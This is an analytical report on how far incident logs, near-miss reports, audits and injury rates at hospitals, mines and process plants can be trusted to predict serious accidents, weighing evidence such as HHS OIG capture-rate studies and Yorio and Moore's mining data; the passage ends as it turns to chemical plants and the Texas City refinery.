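# Using an organization's internal safety paperwork as evidence of accident risk

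## Safety records and the claim that they predict accidents

Hospitals, refineries, mines and laboratories keep safety records. Staff log accidents and near misses, auditors check whether the safety arrangements work, and managers list the repairs they have promised. Regulators, insurers, investors and journalists then use these records to judge how likely the organization is to have a serious accident, although the people who wrote them mostly did not set out to measure that. Safety specialists have debated this use of the records since the 1930s. The debate expanded to include the developers of the most capable AI models in 2026, when their incident records became a public issue.

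A *serious accident* here means one that kills someone, injures many people or does damage on a comparable scale. An example is the 2010 disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in the United States, which killed 29 people. Even accidents that kill one person are rare at any given site. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) counted 668 fatal events at 27,466 US mines from 2000 to 2012, or about one for every 41 mines. Nearly every site has therefore had no deaths, whether its managers are careful or reckless, so anyone who wants to tell the two apart has to look at something that happens more often.

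### Who writes the records, and for whom

An *incident log* is an organization's record of accidents, near misses and unsafe conditions. The log required by US federal law is narrower and covers only injuries and illnesses. The federal regulation *Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (2001) requires employers to enter each new work-related case that results in death, days away from work, restricted duties, loss of consciousness or treatment beyond first aid. The employer judges whether a case qualifies. According to a note to the rule, an entry does not imply fault, but it can still hurt a site manager whose bonus depends on the injury rate. Very small firms and some entire industries need not keep the log unless the government asks. Universities and scientific research services are among the exempt industries, so their laboratories may lawfully have no injury log,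 though they must still report deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and the loss of an eye.

A *near miss* is an event that caused no harm but easily could have. The person who reports it usually saw it happen, and often made the mistake. English hospitals record near misses and harmful events in the same national system, and reporting is mostly voluntary. According to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026), the system received 804,069 incidents in the first three months of 2026, and 94.2% of those graded for physical harm had caused little or none. A nurse who files a report spends time on it and may be blamed, but the hospital may fix something as a result.

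US mines instead work from a list of events that they must report even when nobody is hurt. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) gives examples, including unplanned roof falls, ignitions of gas or dust, floods, hoist failures and fires that burn for more than half an hour. Roof falls made up 73% of the near misses in the data that Moore and colleagues used. Powered haulage (trucks, conveyors and the like) made up less than half a percent, although it was the leading cause of death, at 29%. Few haulage near misses are recorded because the list leaves out events such as a truck just missing a miner.

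An *internal audit* is a check that an organization commissions to find out whether its safety arrangements exist and work. US refineries and chemical plants that handle dangerous quantities of certain substances must carry one out at least every three years. The rule, also in the eCFR, requires at least one person who knows the process to take part. The employer must write up the findings, document a response to each, and keep the two latest reports. The auditor may be a colleague of the people being audited, or a contractor who would like to be hired again. Each finding also creates work, because someone must document that the plant has dealt with it.

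A list of *corrective actions* contains the steps an organization records as its response to an incident or a finding. The managers responsible for the problem generally write the list for their superiors and for any regulator who asks, and they look better when the items close quickly. Recording that the operator was retrained closes an item just as well as installing a new valve. The quality of the list also depends on whether anyone worked out what went wrong. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety engineer Fred Manuele recounts that he had reviewed more than 1,700 incident investigation reports and judged the information on causes inadequate in about 80% of them.

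An *inspection report* lists the violations that an outside official or accrediting body finds when visiting a site and comparing it with a set of rules. Its main advantage is that the inspector loses nothing by recording a fault. However, the inspector sees the site for a few days at most, sometimes after the managers have had notice to tidy up. The organization also has reason to contest the wording, because it may face fines, orders or the loss of its accreditation.

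### Slips, leaks and precursors

All of these records mix largely unrelated events. *Personal safety* is the prevention of everyday injuries to individual workers, such as a mechanic slipping on a wet stair and breaking a wrist. *Process safety* is the prevention of fires, explosions and releases from the plant itself, such as a corroded pipe leaking flammable vapour. Non-slip stairs might prevent the mechanic's fall, but they would not stop the pipe from leaking. A refinery can therefore go years without a broken wrist and still be close to an explosion, and an outsider who sees only the injury log could not tell.

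*Precursors* are the lesser events most worth a reader's attention. They share a causal path with a serious accident and needed only one more failure to produce it. Suppose a fuel tank keeps filling because its gauge has stuck and its high-level alarm has failed, and a passing operator shuts the valve by hand. Nobody is hurt and nothing spills, but without the operator the tank would have overflowed. The refinery rule comes close to this idea by requiring employers to start investigating, within 48 hours, any incident that "could reasonably have resulted in" a catastrophic release. A dropped spanner that lands beside someone's foot is also a near miss, but it isn't a precursor to an explosion because no further failure would turn it into one.

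### What a logged count is made of

People who see a log with 72 entries tend to think that 72 things went wrong. More exactly, 72 is a product:

**logged incidents = incidents that happened × share noticed × share of those reported**

Multiplying the two shares gives the *capture rate*, the share of actual incidents that entered the record. All three terms change, but the log shows only the result. An invented hospital ward over three years illustrates the problem.

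| Year | Incidents that happened | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Logged incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50% | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 120 | 75% | 80% | 72 |
| 3 | 240 | 50% | 25% | 30 |

In year 2 the ward gets better monitoring and a manager who thanks people for speaking up. Incidents fall by 40% and the log grows by 80%. In year 3 the manager leaves, the ward is short of staff, incidents double, and the log shrinks by more than half. Anyone who had only the last column would get both changes backwards. (The example assumes that the mix of incidents stays the same. If it does not, even the true count can mislead, since a hundred fewer mislaid charts do not make up for one more failure of the oxygen supply.)

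Dividing incident counts by a *denominator*, the amount of activity in which the incidents could occur, corrects for an organization's size but not for incidents that go unrecorded. NHS England divides by bed days, one for each bed occupied overnight. In early 2026 the resulting rates for acute trusts, the bodies that run England's general hospitals, still ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. Some trusts may really be almost fourteen times as dangerous as others, but differences in recording alone could also produce this range. Two trusts with the same true rate of 180 would show rates of 9 and 124 if the first recorded 5% of its incidents and the second 69%.

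### Three questions that sound like one

"Do safety records predict accidents?" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often gets passed off as evidence for another.

The claim that safety records predict accidents can mean that they distinguish risky organizations from safe ones. To test this, a researcher compares many organizations at once and sees whether those with worse records have a larger number of serious accidents. Differences in size can distort the comparison, because a mine with a thousand workers will have more cut fingers and more deaths than a mine with ten, even if the two are equally careful. Differences in capture rate, the share of incidents that an organization records, can also distort it.

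The claim can also mean that the record warns of a change within one organization. Testing this means comparing this year with last year at the same site, which removes many of the differences between sites. The capture rate may also hold fairly steady for a while, until new software or a new bonus scheme changes it. A record might rank a hundred refineries by risk quite well and still give the manager of any one of them no useful warning. Yorio and Moore complain that most studies of accident ratios never make clear whether the ratios should hold across establishments or within them.

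The remaining meaning is causal, that keeping the record makes the organization safer. Testing this well requires a comparison with what would have happened without the record. Preventing accidents can make a record a worse predictor of them. If staff report near misses and engineers promptly fix the problems those reports reveal, a burst of reports comes before a year with few accidents, and a statistician would score the log as a poor predictor.

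### Heinrich's triangle

The oldest of the competing views about these records is that small events predict large ones. Herbert William Heinrich, an engineer at the Travelers Insurance Company, published the best-known version in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Drawn as a triangle with the 300 at the base, the estimate suggests that reducing the common events at the bottom will also make the major injury at the top rarer.

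Shortly before the book, Heinrich had complained in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* that insurers' accident records were nearly useless for prevention, because insurers had designed them for setting premiums. If a worker removed the guard from a lathe against instructions and was injured, the insurer's code filed the case under metalworking machines, then lathes, then gears, so an engineer could not learn from it why the guard was off.

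Yorio and Moore distinguish two claims in the triangle. The first is that events become rarer as severity rises, and the second is that minor and severe events have similar causes. Nearly all the triangle's practical value depends on the second claim. A plant could have 29 cut hands for every explosion, which would fit the triangle, but giving workers better gloves would not prevent explosions.

Heinrich's wording on this point changed between editions. Manuele, a severe critic, found that the 330 accidents "all have the same cause" in the 1931 edition, are "of the same kind" in the second, and also involve the same person in the third. Heinrich explained none of these changes. Manuele points out that, read literally, the late version means a builder who steps into an open hole on the tenth floor has ten chances in eleven of being unhurt. Nobody has been able to find Heinrich's data to check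 which version is right. The sample size is also uncertain. Heinrich's fourth edition mentions a study of over 5,000 cases, while Yorio and Moore write of approximately 50,000 incidents.

The word "major" is also misleading. Heinrich meant any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and Manuele concludes that almost anything beyond first aid would have qualified. The original triangle was therefore hardly about deaths or explosions. Later users put more severe outcomes at the top. A US Air Force graphic, Arnold Air Force Base's *Too many incidents*, still presents the ratio as 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for each serious injury.

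Some of the criticism goes too far. In *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, Busch (2019) argues that modern authors attribute claims to Heinrich that his texts do not support. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015), an analysis of European accident data, describes the intention more modestly, as learning from the many minor accidents how to prevent the more serious ones. This could be possible even without a fixed ratio of minor to serious accidents. It is the version worth testing, and the mining data provide the best test so far.

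### Many reports as a sign of health

People who run hospital reporting systems tend to hold nearly the opposite view. They reason that staff report when they notice problems, trust their managers and expect something to be done, and that a hospital with such staff is probably a good place to be a patient. They are therefore reassured when staff file many reports and worried when they file few. NHS England holds a more cautious version of this view. It says that a low rate "may represent under-recording" and a high rate may reflect a more open culture, and that neither should be used to judge safety.

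There is some evidence that workplace culture affects how many incidents staff report. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, compared English hospitals' reporting rates with the results of a staff survey. Rates were higher where staff said the hospital encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and lower where they said it punished the people involved (−0.18). Both correlations are weak. The researchers also found no significant link between reporting rates and mortality, so their results don't support treating a large number of reports as a sign of either danger or safety. Favourable views of safety don't guarantee full reporting either. *From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities*, a study of surgical departments, describes such views alongside relatively low reporting.

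The view that a high count of incident reports reflects a healthy reporting culture can't be tested from the log alone. If a rising count is taken to show candour and a falling count to show improvement, no log could count as evidence against the hospital that keeps it. Testing the view requires an estimate, from a source other than the log, of the share of incidents that get reported.

### Paperwork that has lost touch with the danger

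A more sceptical view is that the records may be poor evidence of either high or low accident risk. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", the activities an organization carries out in the name of safety, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance. It may also prevent injuries, but organizations often do it for other purposes, and a reader who ignores those purposes will misunderstand the documents. Presumably an audit can reassure a client or satisfy a regulator whether or not it reduces the risk of a burst pipe.

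This claim is weaker than it may sound, since Rae and Provan allow that safety work can contribute to the safety of work, but it does shift the burden of proof. A complete set of audits, procedures and closed actions would count as evidence of low risk only after somebody had shown that, in this industry and for this kind of accident, more complete records go with lower risk.

Manuele describes a death that shows how much a site's safety records can differ from its practice. The site produced a highly toxic gas with no smell or colour, and its detection and alarm system was wearing out. An internal auditor recommended a better system and urgent maintenance of the old one. Management declined to replace it and cut the maintenance staff by a third. The site then adopted a written procedure that required workers to test for gas before entering the enclosed area, but supervisors let them enter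 without testing. The detector and the alarm both failed, and a worker went in and died, even though the audit had correctly identified the problem and following the procedure would have saved the worker's life.

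## Estimating how many incidents were never reported: evidence from hospitals

To measure a log's capture rate, researchers need a second, independent record of the same events. Hospitals have one in their patient notes. Doctors and nurses write down test results, drug doses, operations and observations for every patient because the next shift needs them, and these notes often show harm that nobody reported as an incident.

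### How reviewers find unreported harm

Reading every patient's chart in full would cost too much, so nurses or pharmacists first scan a random sample of charts for "triggers", such as a sudden order to stop a drug, an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. A trigger alone doesn't prove harm, so when reviewers find one, they read further to see whether treatment harmed the patient. A physician then confirms or rejects the case. The best-known version of this method is the Global Trigger Tool, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US patient safety organization. Researchers then ask the hospital which of the confirmed events were in its reporting system. The share that were is the capture rate.

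*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), used this approach to estimate a national rate. Investigators took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, whose hospital stays ended in October 2008. Physicians reviewed 420 cases in which a nurse had found signs of harm, the billing codes showed a condition the patient did not have on arrival, or the patient was back in hospital within 30 days. They identified 302 harmful events. The investigators then described each event to the hospital and asked whether staff had reported it. Hospitals gave answers for 293 events, of which their reporting systems had captured 40.

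The hospitals had captured 14% of the harmful events (95% confidence interval 10% to 18%). The capture rate for serious harm (13%) was statistically indistinguishable from the rate for temporary harm (14%), although people often assume that staff report at least the worst cases. The hospitals had captured only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The missing cases included a fatal septic shock and four deaths from bleeding after blood-thinning drugs.

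The kind of event mattered much more than its severity:

| Type of harm | Events found in charts | Events captured |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Early-stage or unstaged pressure ulcer | 19 | 5 |
| Delirium or confusion from medication | 29 | 7 |
| Low blood sugar from medication | 17 | 2 |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |

Falls made up under 2% of the harm in the charts but 12.5% of the harm the hospitals captured. A fall happens at one moment and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas harm that develops over several days is easier to miss. A manager who set priorities from the log would therefore spend too much on falls, and several hospital administrators told HHS OIG in interviews that they worried about this.

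### Why staff had not reported the rest

The administrators thought that staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable (HHS OIG's online summary gives 61%), and that another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. These figures are informed guesses, because the administrators were explaining about two years later why their colleagues had not reported the events. The most common explanations were that nobody had made a visible error and that the harm was a known side effect. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews had a list of the events that staff must report.

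The inspector general's office counts harm "regardless of preventability, severity or cause", as BenefitsPRO (2025) quotes it. Many hospitals do not, and they could fairly object that a known side effect is not an incident. A rough calculation on the hospitals' own terms includes only events that staff had reported or that were of a kind they usually report. These made up 38% of the total. Staff had reported 14% of the total, or a little over a third of what their own administrators expected. The true reporting rate may be somewhat higher, because some hospitals may have lost old reports or been unwilling to hand them over.

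### The follow-up of 2025

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, applies the same method to patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the events were absent from the hospitals' systems, and investigators could not tell whether another 16% had been captured. A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), reports that hospitals had definitely captured 94 of 266 events, or 35%. The capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%, so it may have been well below the half that the first report's title implies.

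The memo treats the change since 2012 as a sign of improvement, and some of it probably is, but the investigators also broadened their question. In 2012 they asked only about incident reporting systems, and in 2025 they added "or other surveillance systems". Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals had most often flagged the captured events through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). Hospitals may have become much better at detecting harm by computer while their nurses and doctors report about as little as before. The 2025 figure is therefore unsuitable for correcting a log made up only of staff reports.

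Differences in what counts as harm still explain much of the gap. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* says that staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, and that several hospitals wanted reports only of death or serious injury. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of events, compared with 46% at other hospitals, so comparing raw logs would tend to make a teaching hospital look safer than it is relative to an ordinary one. HHS OIG thought the difference might be due to more complex care at teaching hospitals.

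Even fewer events are reported to authorities outside the hospital. Of the 94 captured events, Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 to an outside body, and HHS OIG could confirm that they had reported 5. The events that were never reported to a state included two that contributed to deaths and two that caused permanent harm. In the 2008 sample of 293 events, state rules covered 35 and hospitals had reported 3, so state databases would have contained about 1% of the events.

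### Three hospitals that took safety seriously

Weak safety programmes do not seem to explain the low reporting rates. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) chose three large US hospitals with well-established programmes, outside research money and awards for their safety work. They reviewed 795 patient records from October 2004 and compared three ways of detecting harm. The trigger tool found 354 harmful events, an automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4.

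At one of the hospitals, a prize-winning one, the trigger tool found 161 harmful events, which affected about a third of patients. The voluntary system recorded none of them. The voluntary systems also missed all 22 events in the two most severe categories, the worse of which is death.

There are two reasons to treat the exact ratio with care. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool, partly funded the study, and all the authors had ties to it. The counts for the three methods also add up to exactly 393, the total number of events found. Normally, more than one method would find some of the same events, so the researchers may have credited each event to a single method, which would understate how many the voluntary systems caught. This probably makes little difference. At the hospital with no reports, a separate and fuller review of the same patients found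 that the trigger tool had identified 95% of those who were harmed and the voluntary system had identified none.

Chart review also misses events that nobody wrote down, and a near miss often leaves no trace in a chart. These capture rates therefore apply only to harm and do not indicate what share of near misses a hospital records.

### Do English hospitals with more reports do better?

A capture rate helps correct one hospital's count, but finding out whether hospitals with many reports tend to be safer requires comparing many hospitals. Howell and colleagues had 5,879,954 reports from 148 English hospital trusts, filed between 2003 and 2013. Staff filed 66,931 reports from 2003 to 2005 combined, and over a million in a single year by 2013. The researchers attribute the growth to the spread of the reporting system and to staff becoming more willing to report. A collapse in care would not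 easily explain such an increase.

To compare trusts, they divided each trust's reports from 2011 (399,751 in total) by its admissions. The median trust had 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. They then checked whether trusts that ranked high on reporting also ranked high or low on other measures, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical rankings). Afterward, they ran a regression to allow for differences in staffing and teaching status.

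The correlation between hospitals' reporting rates and their mortality was −0.01. Mortality was measured with an official index that divides a hospital's deaths, including those within 30 days of discharge, by the number expected from its patients' ages and illnesses. Reporting rates were not significantly related to patients' ratings of their care either.

The tables in Howell and colleagues' paper do not support its abstract's claim that hospitals where staff reported more incidents had fewer litigation claims. A US government summary of the paper repeats that claim. The correlation between reports and claims per bed was −0.15, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.12), and the regression was far from significant (p = 0.49). When the researchers looked only at reports of actual harm, hospitals with more claims reported more harm (p = 0.01). The researchers suggest that staff may file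 a report when they expect a patient to sue.

The staff survey is more informative about what drives reporting. Besides the weak links with encouragement and punishment, reporting rates were somewhat higher in trusts where staff said managers told them about incidents (correlation 0.23), gave feedback on changes (0.20) and kept reports confidential (0.17). The reporting rate was not significantly related to whether staff had seen an incident in the past month (0.09), though one would expect a clearer link if the rate mainly followed the number of incidents. However, the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 7% of the variation in trusts' rankings, so reporting culture, as this survey measures it, leaves nearly all of the variation unexplained.

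An earlier study of the same national system, *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009), also found no correlation between high reporting and poor outcomes. According to Howell and colleagues, Hutchinson's team used data from about two years after reporting began and attributed the lack of correlation to low reporting. Low reporting can't be the whole explanation, because if every hospital had reported the same small share of its incidents, the hospitals would still have ranked in about the right order. The correlation was also still missing in 2011, when staff were reporting far more.

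### The nursing units that seemed to make more mistakes

The share of incidents that gets recorded also varies within a single hospital. In research published in 1996, Amy Edmondson of Harvard compared medication errors in eight hospital units and expected to find fewer where teams worked well together. According to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of the work, detected error rates were instead higher in units whose members rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

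Edmondson then had a second researcher, who didn't know the results or the hypothesis, interview and observe the staff. In the two units with the most reported mistakes, nurses described errors as natural and normal to document, and said they weren't afraid to tell the manager. A nurse in a punitive unit said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad" (quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, 2001). Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on the errors people make and their willingness to report them, and that willingness may matter more where mistakes have serious consequences.

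The interviews make this explanation more convincing than the correlation alone would, and the study gives good reason to think that fear suppresses reports. But it covered only eight units, and nobody had a count of the errors that went undetected, so it doesn't establish that the open units gave patients safer care. Edmondson traced the differences between units to individual doctors and nurse managers, which suggests that a single capture rate for a whole hospital can be an average of very different ward rates.

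### Testing "more reports means safer"

Some regulators already use a version of this inference. According to *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?*, England's Care Quality Commission lists readiness to report incidents among its key indicators of safety. England's general practices averaged about one report each in a year, according to the same paper.

An invented pair of hospitals, treating the same number of similar patients, shows what would have to be true for the inference to work.

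| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 400 | 600 |
| Capture rate | 30% | 14% |
| Logged events | 120 | 84 |

B logs 30% fewer events than A but has 50% more harm. The safer hospital has more reports only because B's capture rate is so much lower. With a capture rate of 20%, B would log 120 events and look identical to A. At 25%, it would log 150 and correctly look worse. B looks safer only if its capture rate is less than two-thirds of A's, because it has one and a half times as much harm.

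Across many hospitals, too, a high count is a sign of safety only if capture rates fall proportionally faster than harm rises. If capture is unrelated to danger, a high count is a sign of danger, though a weak one when capture varies widely. Edmondson's tenfold gap suggests that capture can vary enough for the first condition to hold in some places. Finding out whether it holds in general would require measuring both harm and capture at many hospitals, which none of these studies did.

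Reports and safety may be related even though the English results show almost no correlation between reports and deaths. Dangerous hospitals may have more incidents to report while safe ones report a larger share of theirs, and the two effects could cancel out. The mortality index is also a poor measure of safety, since Howell and colleagues cite research that found only weak associations between it and avoidable deaths. And with 148 trusts, a measured correlation of −0.01 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.15, which rules out a strong relation with mortality in either direction but not a weak one. The number of reports a hospital files should therefore, on its own, leave an estimate of its safety roughly unchanged.

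### What to ask for

The most useful thing to request is an independent sample, in which outside reviewers search a random set of charts for harmful events and then check whether the log includes them. Dividing the logged count by the capture rate, the share of these events found in the log, gives an estimate of the true number. The sample has to be large for the estimate to be precise. Suppose reviewers at hospital B confirm 50 harmful events and find 7 of them in the log. The capture rate is 14%, but its confidence interval runs from about 7% to 26%, so the true number of events could be anywhere from about 320 to 1,200, given the 84 in the log. With roughly 300 confirmed events, as in the inspector general's studies, the range narrows to about 460 to 840. US accreditors told HHS OIG that they rarely examine how well a hospital's reporting system detects harm, so it isn't safe to assume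 that an accreditor has already done this check.

Without a chart review, an outsider can still compare the log with data that others collected for different reasons, such as insurance claims, laboratory results, pharmacy records of antidotes, and readmissions. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, the office checked nursing homes' records against other data and found that the homes had failed to report 43% of serious falls. Such a comparison can expose a badly incomplete log, but it covers only one type of event, so a good result for falls is little evidence that drug errors are well reported.

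It also helps to know who files the reports. Nurses had filed 31 of the 40 reports that HHS OIG traced in 2012. If surgeons at a hospital almost never report, its log probably misses complications that only a surgeon would recognize, even if it has many entries. Reports often omit the reporter's role. In the English data, only 16% recorded the type of staff member.

The mix of severities can help explain a change in the total number of reports. In England, 70% of reports described no harm, and the people reporting judged that 0.9% involved severe harm or death. If reports of harmless events double while reports of injuries stay level, staff have probably become more willing to report. If reports of harmless events halve but reports of deaths and severe injuries do not, the more likely explanation is that staff have stopped reporting minor events, and asking them could show what changed.

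## Deciding which minor events warn of a serious accident: evidence from mines and process plants

Even a log that recorded every incident would need sorting, because many of its entries may have nothing to do with serious accidents. Heinrich's triangle implies that minor events in general are informative about serious ones. US mines allow a good test of this idea because the law requires them all to report the same kinds of event, and each mine has a permanent identification number. Researchers can therefore check whether a mine with many small incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next.

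### Two studies of American mines

Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 mines that operated for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. Nearly half were sand and gravel mines, and a fifth were coal mines. For each mine and year, they recorded whether anyone had died and how many less serious incidents of each of four grades the mine had reported the year before. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a fatal year. Only about 3 in every 1,000 mine-years were fatal, and for events this rare, odds and probabilities are almost the same. A multiplier of 1.10 therefore means that a fatal year is about 10% more likely.

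They first tested each grade of incident alone, then put all four grades into one model with the hours employees had worked. In a second study, *Lagging or leading?*, Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) applied a similar method to 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, many of which were also in the first study.

| One more incident in the previous year | 2000–2012, tested alone | 2000–2012, allowing for hours and other incidents | 2006–2017, allowing for hours |
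|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 | not significant |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (not significant) | × 1.02 |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (not significant) | × 1.04 |
| Near miss | × 1.08 | × 1.02 | × 1.03 |

The large effects in the first column of results mostly reflect the size of the mine. In the combined model, doubling the hours worked raised the odds of a death by about 70%, as much as roughly 27 extra near misses would. Most mines report no near misses in a typical year, so hours worked are a better guide than the incident log to which mine will have the next death.

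Yorio and Moore are reluctant to dismiss the unadjusted figures in the first column. Long hours produce minor incidents as well as deaths, so they argue that adjusting for hours may hide part of a real effect. Moore and colleagues treat the two sets of figures as upper and lower bounds. But a reader who wants to know whether a mine is more dangerous than others of its size needs the adjusted figures, which are small.

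Both papers also give about 83 as the number of near misses that have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury. This figure is wrong because it comes from dividing 6.63 by 0.08. Effects multiply in this kind of model, and 1.08 multiplied by itself about 25 times gives 6.63, so the number should be about 25. With the adjusted figures, it is about 16.

Only near misses predicted deaths in both studies. Disabling injuries predicted deaths only in the first study, and the two milder grades of injury did so only in the second. Yorio and colleagues say that this inconsistency calls a systematic relationship into question. Some of it may come from the models, since the second study, unlike the first, tested each grade separately. Mines with many lost-day injuries also tend to have many other reportable injuries (a correlation of 0.66 in the first study), so it is hard to separate their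 effects in a model that includes both.

Counting lost days instead of injuries gave a pattern more like a triangle. Mines that lost more than 100 working days to injury in a year were 2.7 times as likely to have a death the next year as mines that lost none, after adjusting for hours worked. Mines that lost 17 to 100 days were about 1.8 times as likely, and those that lost 1 to 16 days showed no detectable difference. Moore and colleagues found that lost days predicted deaths best. But they tried several sets of cut-offs before choosing these, which tends to make a pattern look clearer than it would in new data.

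### Did the minor events share a cause with the deaths?

Moore and colleagues list the ten most common causes for each grade of event, and the lists look quite different.

| Cause | Deaths | Permanent disabilities | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage | 28.9% | 14.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 18.8% | 23.9% | 11.3% | under 0.3% |
| Roof falls | 8.8% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 73.2% |
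| Handling materials | under 1.4% | 46.3% | 33.7% | under 0.3% |

Lifting and moving materials caused a third of the lost-day injuries and almost none of the deaths. Haulage and machinery together caused 48% of deaths and 39% of permanent disabilities, but only 21% of lost-day injuries. This may be why a disabling injury had the largest effect in the first study.

It is harder to explain why near misses predict deaths. An unplanned roof fall could easily have killed someone, and Yorio and Moore suggest that this is the reason. But roof falls caused fewer than one death in ten. If a shared cause were the whole explanation, roof-fall near misses should mainly predict roof-fall deaths. Nobody has tested this, because Moore and colleagues had too few deaths to analyse each cause separately.

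Another explanation is that near-miss rates partly reflect the type of mine. A sand and gravel pit has no roof to fall in, whereas an underground coal mine has a roof, explosive gas and cramped haulage roads. In the first study, mines about to have a fatal year had reported nearly seven times as many near misses per hour worked as other mines, but only about twice as many lost-day injuries. Neither study's models adjust for the type of mine, so some of the apparent warning may only reflect the danger of underground mining.

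The models also don't separate differences between mines from changes within one mine. Moore and colleagues write that lesser events predict deaths "within that same mine", and they do match each death to the same mine's earlier incidents. But a mine that is always dangerous, with many near misses and an occasional death, would produce this result even if its near misses never rose before a death. The studies are therefore decent evidence that near misses help rank mines by risk, but weak evidence that a rise in near misses warns of a death.

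The second study also examined what mines reported after a fatal year. They reported 67% more near misses than their hours worked would predict, while their injury counts did not change significantly. Yorio and colleagues think a death makes miners more willing to report. If so, a mine's log may look worst when everyone there has become more careful. The type of mine could explain some of this result too.

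Yorio and Moore's data are not enough to support their conclusion that mines can reduce deaths by reducing minor incidents. They found that mines with more minor incidents tended to have more deaths, but they did not observe what happened when a mine tried to reduce its minor incidents. The second paper, by contrast, states that its results are not evidence of causation.

### The case against the recordable injury rate

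Most outsiders see only a single number, the total recordable incident rate, rather than a log as detailed as the mines'. The rate is the number of injuries serious enough for the federal log per 200,000 hours worked. Since 100 full-time employees work about that many hours a year, it is roughly the percentage of workers injured annually. Companies use it to choose contractors and evaluate managers.

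Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* that the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is nearly useless for measuring safety performance. Using 15 years of monthly records from ten companies involved in construction, they fitted a model to each company's past rates and tested how well it estimated later ones. The best model succeeded in 2% to 4% of trials, and reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data. They also found no association between TRIR and deaths.

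Recordable injuries are too rare for a small difference in rates to mean much. In one invented example, a company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, and another with 24 injuries in 6 million hours has a rate of 0.8. Chance could account for the difference, even though the second company looks almost twice as safe, because the first company's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.0 and the second's from 0.5 to 1.2.

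This part of the argument is sound even without data from the ten companies. The finding about deaths is weaker. The paper gives no estimate of the association or margin of error, so readers can't tell whether the data ruled out a useful link or were too sparse to reveal one. It also states that the records cover 3.26 trillion working hours, which would require the ten companies to employ over 100 million people full time. The true figure may be billions of hours. Hallowell and colleagues do deserve some credit for candour in listing several of their own earlier studies that relied on the rate.

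The results from the ten companies conflict less with the mining studies than they appear to. After allowing for hours worked, Yorio and Moore found that one more ordinary injury changed the odds of a death by about 1%, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. A sample of ten companies could hardly reveal an effect that small. The mining studies could detect effects of 2% to 4% only because they pooled tens of thousands of sites and several hundred fatal events.

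Ten extra near misses would raise the yearly chance of a death at an average mine from about 3.1 to 3.8 in 1,000. An effect this small can still help a regulator decide which of several thousand mines to watch, but it is much less useful to the manager of a single mine. Short records are even less useful. When Yorio and Moore used incidents from the preceding months instead of the preceding year to predict deaths, the effects disappeared, because nearly all the monthly counts were zero.

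The kind of event matters as well. The recordable rate counts a cut that needs four stitches the same as a death, and leaves out a falling beam that hits nobody. The mines' near misses came from a list that regulators drew up to cover dangerous events.

In some industries, low injury counts have coincided with more deaths. Yorio and colleagues cite research in construction, where efforts to bring already low injury numbers close to zero were followed by a greater likelihood of deaths. In commercial aviation, research they cite linked more reported incidents to fewer deaths. They also cite Mendeloff and Burns (2013), who found that US states with high death rates tended to have low rates of non-fatal injury. Differences in the share of events that get recorded could produce all of these results. An employer can leave a sprained wrist out of the log far more easily than a death, so under-recording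 lowers the injury count much more than the death count.

### Injury rates at chemical plants

The injury rate should be an even poorer guide to serious accidents at chemical plants, where slips and explosions have little in common. Whether it is a useful guide became a pressing question after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, because the company had taken improving injury rates as a sign that the plant itself was safe.

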